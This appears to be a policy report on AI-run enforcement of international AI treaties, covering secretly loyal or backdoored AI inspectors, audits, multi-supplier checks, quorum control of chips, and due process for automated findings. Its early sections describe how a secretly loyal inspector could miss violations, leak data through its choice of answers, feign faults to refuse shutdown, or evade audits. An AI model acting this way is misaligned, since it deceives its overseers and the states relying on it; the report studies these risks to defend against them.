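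Forethought expects the first generation of AI systems to be the hardest to make secretly loyal, because other AI systems might detect the attempt and oppose it. Systems that were already loyal would then help make later generations loyal. An enforcement agency that trained its own model could still be affected, because it might use a secretly loyal commercial AI system to write the training software.

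*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* notes that a planted loyalty could also fail, because later training might erase it or the model might learn something broader than the attacker intended. For example, a model meant to favour one dictator could start praising authoritarian governments in general, which people would notice. The essay finds little evidence so far that such overly broad learning would stop an attacker.

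Researchers disagree about who is most likely to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. Forethought worries most about the leaders of AI companies, because executives can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the likeliest attackers, because they have money, skilled hackers and a record of sabotage. A state could recruit an engineer who works directly on training, or act through a firm that supplies data or software. Banerjee and Aarne also count misaligned AI systems as possible attackers, since these might tamper with their successors for their own purposes. An enforcement AI built to prevent loss of control could then be serving an AI system that had already escaped human control.

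The companies best able to build an AI inspector are the ones it would inspect, which gives them a conflict of interest. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 unflattering news stories, using 25 prompts. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own makers than on other companies. The researchers found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. They could not tell whether anyone had intended the bias, but a company's model can be a poor judge of that company even if nobody intended it. They think an ordinary user would never notice the bias.

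### What an outside observer would see

Suppose a treaty binds two states, A and B, and its AI inspector secretly favours A. The inspector could help A in at least four ways.

**The enforcement AI overlooks a project in A.** An observer would see a report that lists no violations. If an honest inspector misses one hidden project in ten, a single miss doesn't show that the AI is biased, and A may need only one project. Banerjee and Aarne describe a military version of this problem, in which a drone works normally in tests but fails to attack targets with a certain marking. They also imagine a coding system that adds security flaws so rarely that the total stays within the normal range for software written by AI.

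If a biased AI inspector falsely accused B, an observer would see only a few extra alarms. Suppose that B has 200 sites and an honest inspector wrongly flags 1% of them each year, or about two. A biased inspector that raises four false alarms a year could seem unlucky, because an honest one would raise four or more in about 14% of years. Over five years, the biased inspector would raise about 20 false alarms instead of 10. An honest inspector would have only about a 0.3% chance of raising that many, but by then B would have spent five years under suspicion. The extra alarms could also have an innocent explanation, such as software in B's data centres that was rare in the model's training data.

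**The AI inspector leaks inspection data to party A.** An observer would see it sometimes ask for another file, take longer to reply or return a verdict of "unresolved". If it encodes the data in its choice among defensible answers, checking each answer's accuracy will not reveal the leak.

**It refuses a lawful order to shut down a project in A.** The refusal might look like a request for clearer instructions, a technical fault or a legal objection. Developers may train enforcement AI to refuse unlawful orders, so a refusal could mean that the safeguard is working. Forethought notes that it is hard to specify what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about the law, or when the system has too little information to judge. The best clue would be how the inspector responds to the same order against B, but a comparable case may never arise.

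In all four cases, an observer would have to compare how the inspector treats each state across many decisions. This could expose a bias that affects the inspector's everyday work, but probably not a loyalty that stays inactive until a critical decision.

### Checking the model and its history

Auditors can look for a secret loyalty by questioning the model or by checking its training data. Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that questioning mostly missed a loyalty planted in small open models, even when the auditors knew whom it favoured, while checks of the training data found it. Four months earlier, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) had guessed that questioning would probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. The new result weakens that guess, but the loyalty in the experiment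 was very narrow, and one that affected more of a model's behaviour would give auditors more chances to notice it.

Inspecting the training data is therefore a promising defence, although Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might prepare data that looks harmless. Inspectors also need to know that they have seen all the data. Forethought wants companies to keep tamper-proof records of everything that goes into training. Companies could also assign different stages of development to different teams and have several people review the code, so that anyone planting a secret loyalty would need accomplices.

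A record of development does not help if someone replaces the finished model. To detect a swap, auditors can compute a hash of the model they examined, store copies of the hash in several places and regularly compare it with that of the model in use. A match shows that nobody has changed the model since the audit, but not that the model did not already secretly serve someone. Forethought suspected in January that frontier companies relied on audits alone, without reliable protection against swaps or a complete record of training data. An enforcement agency that bought a model from one of them might not be able to reconstruct its history.

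Rival states have a strong reason to check whether an enforcement AI is secretly loyal to one of the others, so auditors from several parties should be more thorough than one regulator. They would also know whom to suspect. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority people or institutions that a frontier model might secretly serve. For an AI inspector under a treaty, the suspects might be the member governments, the developer's executives and a few large companies.

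Auditors could give the inspector similar evidence of breaches and say that some came from A and some from B. If the inspector missed 10% of B's breaches and 30% of A's, the auditors would need about 60 test breaches for each state to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it missed 15% of A's instead, they would need nearly 700 for each. The agency could also remove names from real evidence before the inspector saw it, though the language of the documents or the make of the chips might still reveal the country.

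These tests work only if the model cannot tell them from real inspections, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that models can sometimes recognise an evaluation. Wider access also carries a risk, because an attacker who knows exactly how the auditors test a model can keep adjusting a planted loyalty until the model passes. Forethought therefore suggests that companies may have to keep some details of their audits secret. Under a treaty, each side could keep its own tests private and run them on the same copy of the model.

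### Systems from different suppliers

An agency could also buy AI systems from several companies and have them check each other. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that this works better against secret loyalties than against misalignment. If alignment is very hard, every company's model may be misaligned, but an attacker who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted the others. If three models examine the same evidence and one has a secret loyalty, the other two should disagree with it.

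Suppose A has a 5% chance of corrupting any one supplier's system. If two systems are independent, A has a 0.25% chance of corrupting both. The agency could open an investigation whenever either system raised an alarm, so A would have to corrupt both to hide a project. It could also require both to agree before it treated a finding as established, so A would have to corrupt both to frame B. But the agency would investigate more innocent sites, and one corrupt or faulty system could block a justified finding.

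But systems from different suppliers may still share a weakness. If both suppliers adapted the same base model, a loyalty hidden in that model could affect both systems, and A's chance of corrupting them would return to about 5%. The suppliers might also have trained their systems on the same tampered data, or used the same company's AI to write their code. Forethought warns that several organisations can build military AI and still have a single point of failure if they all depend on one AI project. Shared data can also give models without hidden loyalties the same blind spots, so two systems that agree may both be wrong. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore recommends that governments buy their evaluation tools from different sources than the systems they evaluate.

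Two American companies might share no technology and still answer to the same president. For a treaty between the United States and China, an American system and a Chinese one would be more politically independent, as long as neither was built on the other's models.

The checkers also need similar abilities, because a much weaker model may not understand what a stronger one is doing. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that one company will more likely than not pull far ahead as AI speeds up its own development. Capability restraint could make this less likely by keeping several companies close together. But a regime that merged frontier development into one shared project would eliminate the independent suppliers. Forethought expects such a project to know far more about creating and detecting secret loyalties than anyone auditing it.

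### Evidence that would justify trust

A clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalties unless the auditors have shown that they can find them. They could do so in blind trials, where one team prepares a set of models, some with hidden loyalties, and other teams try to identify which ones. Forethought cites a similar exercise in which teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise attempts to compromise frontier models. States that shared an inspector would need to run such exercises together, with each side trying to fool the other.

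Suppose that, before the audit, there is a 10% chance that the AI inspector has a secret loyalty. If the auditors catch half of all secret loyalties and never flag a model without one, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If they catch 95%, it falls to about 0.6%. The auditors have to measure their detection rate on models as capable as the inspector, because results from small models may not carry over to large ones that are better at hiding a loyalty.

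Each government would also have reason to ask for a complete record of how the inspector was made, including any base model and any AI systems that helped build it. The record should match the copy in use, and the audits should start again after every update. An independently built system should reach verdicts similar to the inspector's on the same evidence, including on breaches that each side has secretly staged as tests.

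How much of this evidence is enough depends on the AI inspector's job. If it can only suggest where to look and people check its findings, a hidden loyalty could conceal a project or waste human inspectors' time. If it can cancel chip licences by itself, the same loyalty could shut down a country's data centres before anyone reviewed the decision. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring AI systems in use and blocking harmful actions, because nobody may ever be certain that a model has no hidden loyalty. They also consider all the main defences, including this one, seriously underdeveloped. States that wanted to use AI inspectors soon would therefore have good reason to let them search and compare evidence, but not stop projects.

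## Whether rivals can share control of enforcement AI

Even an AI inspector with no hidden loyalty has to take orders from someone. Rival states could share control of those orders through a quorum, in which an action requires approval from at least *k* of *n* parties. With five parties and a quorum of three, two parties acting together could neither order a shutdown nor block one.

A quorum can be a legal rule, but cryptography can also build it into equipment. The simplest way is to give each party its own signing key and have the chip count valid signatures before it obeys a command. Another is to divide a single key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that works like this for a quorum of two:

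1. The secret is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. If the secret is 7, the line might be *y* = 7 + 3*x*.
2. Each party receives one point on the line, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16).
3. One point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere.
4. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret.

A quorum of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and larger quorums use more complicated curves. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. One weakness is that whoever combines the points has the whole key from then on. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each party compute part of a signature, so the complete key never exists in one place.

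### What the parties would have to share

Dividing the shutdown key achieves little if one party controls everything else. A state that could change the AI's instructions on its own could make it produce false evidence, which might lead the other parties to sign a shutdown in good faith.

| What the parties share | What one party could do alone | What happens if they can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the AI model | Add a hidden loyalty | The old model stays in use, with its flaws |
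| Instructions | Search for dissidents instead of data centres | The old instructions still apply |
| Access to data | Take another party's secrets | The data stay sealed |
| Findings | Hide a breach or announce a false one | No official finding exists |
| Shutdown commands | Disable a rival's chips | The suspected project continues |

Each of these could have a different quorum. A state would probably insist on a veto over access to its own secrets. Findings should be easier to release, because otherwise a guilty state and its allies could suppress them. The system could send each finding to every party at once and require a quorum only to declare a breach.

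Changing the quorum should be harder than making an ordinary decision. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that an update to a chip's rules could change how the chip accepts future updates. If three of five parties can approve any update, they can approve one that removes the other two.

### How many approvals to require

Suppose that five parties decide independently. Each has a 10% chance of joining an abuse and a 20% chance of blocking a justified action. The chance that exactly *j* of *n* parties join an abuse is

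C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

where *p* is each party's chance of joining and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* parties from *n*. Adding the results for every *j* from the quorum upwards gives the chance that the abuse succeeds. A similar sum gives the chance that too few parties approve a justified action.

| Approvals required | Chance that an abuse succeeds | Chance that a justified action fails |
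|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

If opportunities for abuse and for justified action are equally common, requiring three approvals is the best choice for anyone who thinks an abuse is between 0.7 and 25 times as bad as a failure to act. Below that range, two approvals are better than three, and requiring four makes sense only above it.

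These inputs are invented, and the assumption that the parties decide independently is the most likely to be wrong. If three of the five parties belong to an alliance and always follow its leader, the leader controls three approvals. The chance of abuse then rises from 0.9% to 10%, and the chance that a justified action fails from 5.8% to 20%. Requiring a fourth approval would cut the chance of abuse to 1.9% and raise the chance of failure only to 23%. The right quorum therefore depends on how many independent groups there are, and alliances can change after the treaty takes effect.

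MIRI's draft treaty starts with a council of two, the United States and China, both of which must agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that requiring fewer parties makes the treaty easier to change. With the same invented inputs, a council of two would allow 1% of abuses, about the same as requiring three of five members to agree, but it would block 36% of justified actions.

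If three of five states could set the rules, three others could outvote the United States or China. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a majority could write a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country, so they expect major states to demand a veto. If every major state has a veto, the state most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are, because it can block anything stricter.

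Weighted voting can leave one country in control of a project that is shared on paper. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a shared project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could win any decision that needs a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. The other founders would be protected more by the equipment, because they would have access to kill switches at the data centres and each would hold part of the encrypted model. But if any one of five founders could use a kill switch alone, and each had an independent 10% chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one would misuse it is about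 41%.

### Permission to stop and permission to continue

A quorum can have the opposite effect on chips with compliance locks, because these chips need approval to keep running. If a licence takes *k* of *n* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to shut the chip down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for operating licences that all or most of a group of governments would have to approve. If all had to approve, any one government could shut down everyone's chips by doing nothing.

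Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could run with a licence from any one of several major states, so disabling it would require all of them to withhold licences. This would protect a hospital from a hostile government. But it would also let each of those states license its own illegal project indefinitely, so the locks would restrain only countries that could not sign licences.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a sealed processor attached to each AI chip, which would check the chip's work against agreed rules. All the approving states would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep using an old one. If the states could not agree on a new version, a majority could extend the current one.

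The extension is there to prevent blackmail. Without it, a state could refuse to sign until the others gave it what it wanted, and all the chips would stop in the meantime. A state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips would have even more reason to refuse, because only its rivals' chips would stop. A majority rule reduces this danger, but with only three approving states, two can still threaten the third.

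Letting a single state extend the rules would solve that problem, but after everyone had agreed to stricter rules, one state could secretly extend the old version for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest using signing devices that number everything they sign, to prevent conflicting approvals. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that proving a state had *not* signed something would probably require evidence from every device that held the state's key.

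A more forgiving design would let chips fall back on a basic set of permissions when the rules expired, so they could still do small jobs or run models that the parties had already judged safe. Deadlock would then do much less harm, since hospitals could keep using existing AI while frontier research stopped. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would be very hard to build into early versions.

None of this is close to use. Ansari rates multiparty control of training runs as "speculative" because nobody has built a prototype. Engineers have yet to settle how to manage the keys, who should sign, or what should happen if a signatory doesn't respond. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists multiparty control among the features that a group of chip-producing states could require, but only in the third phase of its plan, because the features take time to develop.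 Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), and four of the proposals include kill switches. They deliberately leave out institutional structure and disputes over sovereignty, so they don't address who should control the switches.

### Existing ways to divide control

Ansari compares multiparty control to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. In the American Minuteman missile force, two officers have to turn their keys together, and normally a second launch centre has to do the same. This prevents one disturbed or disloyal officer from launching a missile. But the officers carry out the president's order, and the president can give it without anyone's approval. Two keys in the same agency would similarly protect against a rogue technician, but not against the government that employs both key holders.

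Computers use a master signing key to check that the internet's address records are genuine, and the people who control this key do not all work for the same employer. ICANN, the organisation that manages the records, keeps the key in two secure buildings in the United States. To use it, at least three of the seven outside volunteers assigned to a building normally have to attend a ceremony, which anyone can watch online. In February 2020 a safe failed to open before a ceremony, and a locksmith had to drill into it. Two months later, during the pandemic, volunteers sent their physical keys to ICANN staff, who held the ceremony without the volunteers present. Both solutions were reasonable, and ICANN carried them out openly. But the people who control a building can get around the quorum rule if the key holders cooperate or the locks are weak, and both buildings are under the same government.

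Rival states share control of the UN Security Council. A decision on sanctions or force requires nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine, although 11 members supported it. If an AI treaty gave the leading developers' governments a veto over shutdowns, the states most able to build dangerous AI could likewise protect their own projects.

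The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran got around this problem by making a deadlock restore sanctions instead of blocking them. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran had seriously broken its commitments. The sanctions would "snap back" after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

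The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after it left the deal. Most Council members said it was no longer a participant, and they did not treat the sanctions as restored. Britain, France and Germany, which were still participants, triggered it on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted and nine voted against. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return by six months also received four votes, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

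Snapback therefore overcame the deadlock, but it did not settle the dispute. Iran, Russia and China called the process invalid, and in October they declared that the resolution behind it had expired. A snapback rule for chip licences would be much more powerful, because a government that rejects restored sanctions can keep trading with Iran, whereas compliance locks would deny a government the use of its chips even if it rejected the decision. The rule would also let one complaint shut down a country's data centres unless the other parties agreed to keep them running. The 2020 dispute suggests that a treaty would need to say exactly who may complain, and whether a state that has left the treaty keeps its key.

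### Seizing the hardware

An obvious objection to shared control is that it lasts only until the government hosting the hardware decides to take full control. Dividing a key between rivals does not stop that government from sending soldiers into the data centre.

The objection is correct about shutdown. A host government can always cut the power, so no quorum can force it to keep an enforcement AI running. The parties could limit the damage by running copies in several countries and sending every finding to all of them immediately. A host that cut the power would then lose its own access to the system, but the copies elsewhere would keep running.

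Seized chips would be harder to use if the locks worked. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit would block an essential operation unless the circuit had recently received a valid licence. A thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an NVIDIA H100. But his main aim is to stop a secret private project with a budget of around $1 billion. He considers it a more ambitious goal to stop a government that openly tries to unlock chips it holds, since that government might have helped to design or manufacture them.

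Taking the host's signing key would not provide a quorum, but destroying keys could do great harm. If a licence requires three of five keys and three are lost, every chip will eventually stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which protects against loss but gives spies more copies to steal.

A state could prepare for a seizure years earlier by putting a backdoor in the equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that rivals who develop verification tools together could hide backdoors that let them fake compliance. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each make a security processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, they would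 have a 63% chance of finding at least one tampered device if a state had secretly used 1,000 of them, and would almost certainly find one if it had used 10,000.

Shared control may be useful even if a determined government can eventually break it. Ansari argues that governance hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspection does, rather than make it impossible. A government acting alone would then have to break seals or expel inspectors to misuse the system. The other parties would notice, and could respond before it had unlocked many chips.

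Whether a government would try depends on what it expects to gain. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of two rivals, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Neither side should break the agreement if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to cheat wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a side can expect to gain from cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

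Locks could make cheating more tempting than monitoring alone would. A state that has secretly learned to break the locks can race ahead while its rivals' chips are still locked. If an agreement only monitors chips, the victim of a breach can immediately use its own chips without restrictions. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on monitoring would probably be more stable, as long as it dealt with the dangers.

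### Licences that the verifier can see but not refuse

In the weaker form of compliance lock that Baker and colleagues describe, the prover would license its own chips, using a small number of chips set aside for the purpose and known to the verifier. The verifier would monitor all communication with these licensing chips, either through network taps or by controlling physical access.

Suppose the company with the secret project in the paper mill had issued its own licences. It would have had to license all 20,000 of its chips, including the 8,000 at the mill, while inspectors could find only 12,000 at its data centre. The verifier would have known that chips were running somewhere else, but it could not have stopped them or threatened to stop the ones answering customers' questions.

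This arrangement avoids most of the problems of a quorum. The prover doesn't need its rivals' signatures, so they cannot blackmail it by withholding them, and it gains no new power to issue licences by seizing its own equipment. Sabotage is still a danger, because an enemy that destroyed the licensing chips could disable all the other chips. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping spare licensing chips in very secure places, where the verifier could confirm that nobody was using them. The prover could also try to break the locks or build a secret licensing chip, so the verifier would still need inspectors and informants.

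Rival states might accept this version much sooner than a shared off-switch, because neither would have to trust the other with its hospitals or its army. But it leaves enforcement to sanctions and other outside pressure, which may be too slow to stop a training run. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran took a month, even though negotiators had designed it to prevent delay.

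## Whether the accused can contest an automated finding

Before anyone imposes sanctions or withholds a licence, somebody has to decide that a party has broken the rules. Software could make that decision in seconds. But if violations are rare, most of the parties that even a good detector flags will be innocent.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an enforcer monitors 10,000 sites, five of which are breaking the limit. Its detector catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. On average, it will flag 4.75 violators and about 100 innocent sites, so any given flagged site is probably innocent.

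A single detector could fix this only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent site in 40,000, the limit for 95% of its alarms to be right. To show with 95% confidence that it met that limit, testers would need to run about 120,000 trials on innocent sites without a false alarm.

Adding a second check is easier. If another detector with the same error rates examines the flagged sites, and its errors are independent of the first one's, it will again flag about 4.5 violators and one innocent site. About 82% of the remaining accusations are then correct, and the enforcer misses only slightly more violators than before.

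But two detectors may make the same mistakes even if nobody has deliberately biased them. A legal program with an unusual pattern of power use, such as a weather simulation, might look like AI training to both. The gain from a second detector shrinks quickly as more of the false alarms have a cause that fools both:

| False alarms with a shared cause | Innocent sites that both detectors flag | Share of joint alarms that are right |
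|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 82% |
| One in ten | 11 | 29% |
| Half | 50 | 8% |
| All | 100 | 4% |

The accused can often provide more independent information than another detector, because the owner of the weather simulation knows what the chips were doing and can show the code. In the case where half of the false alarms have a shared cause, only 8% of accusations are right. If the enforcer asks every accused site for an explanation, and the replies clear 90% of the innocent sites and 10% of the violators, that share rises to about 45%. The 90% and 10% figures are invented, but the example shows how a right of reply can make enforcement more accurate as well as fairer.

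### Citron on automated decisions

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Keats Citron, examines what happens to legal protections when governments automate decisions about people. Due process is the constitutional requirement that the state follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's liberty or property. Citron argues that a hearing protects the accused much less if they never received meaningful notice and the hearing officer tends to assume that the computer is infallible.

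She also points out that programmers inevitably change rules when they translate them into code. In Colorado, they built more than 900 incorrect rules into a public benefits system. Legislators and courts can read a regulation but cannot easily review these changes. A treaty limiting AI development might ban "training" above a threshold, but the detector's code might treat every long, steady job as training.

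American courts usually use a test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide how much procedure a person is due. They weigh what the person could lose and how far a further safeguard would reduce errors against the cost to the government. Citron thinks this works badly for software, because investigating the code has a high fixed cost and the benefits are spread over many cases. If an investigation costs $2 million and each wrongly accused person loses $8,000, no single hearing can justify it, but preventing 250 errors would cover its cost. She would therefore have officials test the system instead of relying on each accused person to find its faults.

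### Robodebt

Two automated systems introduced after Citron's article had many of the faults she described. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a system known as Robodebt to find welfare recipients it had overpaid. The system spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. Averaging the year's income would give A$500 a fortnight, so the person would seem to have hidden A$6,500. People who could not explain such a discrepancy were treated as owing a debt. Previously, compliance officers examined the file and could ask employers for information themselves, according to Royal Commission extracts republished by Self-Employed Australia.

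The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million, according to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The judge thought it should have been obvious that many people on benefits do not have a steady income.

Some people contested their debts and won. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains that a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government kept using it. Government lawyers had also warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Each successful appeal corrected one person's debt without changing the system. An enforcer that lost an appeal over a faulty detector could likewise restore one company's licence and keep using the detector against everyone else.

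The correction came through a class action. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of refunds and the withdrawal of the debts. A Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had not been able to see. The claimants used them to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to that possibility. That claim never went to trial, but in June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The last claimants may not be paid until July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. For others the remedy came too late. The judge noted many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt.

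### MiDAS

Michigan's system, MiDAS, accused people of fraud as well as overpayment. After it flagged an unemployment claim, software could send a questionnaire, decide the case, issue the notice and start collecting the money, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Staff could take over most of these stages. The Sixth Circuit's earlier opinion in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), describes a process in which no human took part in the fraud decision.

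The claimant had ten days to answer multiple-choice questions, including one that asked whether they had intentionally given false information. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan pointed out that the notice did not explain why the agency was suspicious. Some answers, or a failure to reply, automatically led to a finding of fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). But the questionnaires went to online accounts, which people had little reason to check after their benefits ended.

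The best-known error rate for the system, 93%, comes from a review of only some of the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives fuller results. The agency reversed 85% of 40,195 fraud findings that a computer had made alone, and 44% of 22,589 that it had also referred to an investigator. Human review probably helped, although investigators may have received different kinds of cases, but it was certainly not enough, because almost half of the investigators' findings were still wrong.

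In most of the reversed cases, the software had correctly detected that people received money they were not entitled to, but had wrongly classified this as intentional fraud. Similarly, a detector might correctly find that a company's training run exceeded a limit, but be unable to show whether the company hid the excess or miscounted.

Claimants could appeal, but only about 7% of the fraud findings from this period went through the appeals process. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund six months later, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). The agency later accepted that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money.

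The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 but kept collecting money based on earlier findings. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered it to stop collecting until its staff had reviewed each case (Associated Press, 2017). In 2022, seven years after Bauserman sued, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages for due process violations.

### What an accused lab or state would need

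These failures suggest what a company or government would need in order to contest a finding about AI:

- **Notice.** The enforcer has to make sure that a responsible person receives the accusation. It should identify the rule, the chips and the dates, and say what penalty could follow.
- **Evidence.** The accused needs the sensor readings, the detector's measured error rates and a chance to test the detector on harmless work.
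- **Reasons.** A score of 0.97 is not a reason. The enforcer should explain which facts it relied on and why it rejected the other explanations.
- **Time to answer.** A company may need weeks to reconstruct what thousands of chips were doing, so silence after ten days should not count as guilt.
- **A human decision-maker with authority.** This person must be able to reject the software's finding or order new tests, and must have enough time to do so.
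- **Appeal.** A body outside the enforcement agency should hear the case, and penalties should normally wait until it has decided. It also needs the power to order changes to a faulty detector.
- **Remedy.** The enforcer should restore licences, pay for losses, correct its records and look for other cases with the same error.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several of these measures for Australia, including a clear path to review and a pause on recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows recovery to continue. It also recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. An AI enforcer might have to show its detector to experts in confidence instead, because a published detector would be easier to evade.

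Access to the evidence matters because an innocent explanation can be very technical. A verifier might rerun some of a company's declared work and find that the model gives different answers. The company may have lied about which model it used, or the difference may come from the way chips round numbers as they calculate, since adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Baker and colleagues identify six causes of such mismatches and think engineers can eliminate all of them, for example by having both sides use the same random numbers and whole-number arithmetic. A company told only "mismatch" would not know which explanation to investigate.

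### Secret sources, speed and the strike on Al-Shifa

Some evidence is hard to share. If an informant reported the training run in the paper mill, the details might identify the informant, and disclosing an intercepted message could show a rival which of its communications are insecure. If the evidence is withheld, the accused has to answer evidence it cannot see, and a government may have passed on only what suited it, as with the tips to UN inspectors in Iraq.

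British courts sometimes deal with this by appointing a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues for the accused. The advocate normally cannot discuss that evidence with the accused, who may be the only person able to explain it. Rival states would also struggle to agree on a lawyer whom both trusted with their secrets. A better rule might let the enforcer use secret evidence to choose where to inspect, but not to prove a violation. If a tip led inspectors to the mill, the enforcer would have to prove its case with the sensor readings and records they found there.

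Following that rule takes time, which an enforcer may believe it doesn't have. On 20 August 1998, 13 days after al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, US cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. US officials said that soil collected secretly near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They also linked the factory to Osama bin Laden. The strike killed a night watchman and destroyed one of Sudan's main sources of medicine.

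Parts of the American account soon proved wrong. Officials had said that the factory did not make medicines, but it did, and they had not known that a businessman named Salah Idris had bought it several months earlier. Chemists working for Idris found no trace of EMPTA in samples from the ruins. Their finding did not disprove the American result, because they tested different soil after the attack. Sudan asked the UN to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request. Senior American officials continued to defend the strike, and no independent body ever tested the original sample.

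The US government released Idris's frozen bank accounts in 1999 after he sued, but he never received compensation for the factory. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that judges could not review the president's decision to attack it.

The factory could not move, so it is hard to see why taking samples for a few more weeks would have been too dangerous, unless officials expected the factory to supply an attack very soon. A training run near completion might give an enforcer a better reason to hurry. But the enforcer could cut the power or block the network while it checked the finding, and neither would destroy the evidence.

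### Procedures for states and for companies

Arms-control treaties let states dispute technical findings, but political bodies make the final decision. Companies in the European Union can go to court.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical-weapons challenge inspection | EU rules on general-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The IAEA's board of 35 states | An executive council of 41 states | The European Commission |
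| Chance to answer | "Every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the board | Proposed changes to the draft report, then a part in the council's review | Normally at least ten working days before a restriction |
| Independent appeal | None against the board's main findings | No automatic right | EU courts |
| Possible result | Report to the UN Security Council | Collective measures or referral to the UN | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of the model |

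The nuclear procedure can work well when inspectors can test the accused state's explanation. In 2003 they found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which Iran blamed on contaminated equipment from abroad. In 2005 Pakistan, where the equipment came from, provided parts for comparison, and the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles. In September 2005 the board still found that Iran had broken its obligations, because it had concealed other nuclear work. Checking the explanation took about two years, which would be much too slow for most training runs. Standard safeguards agreements allow arbitration of many disputes, but not of a finding that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.

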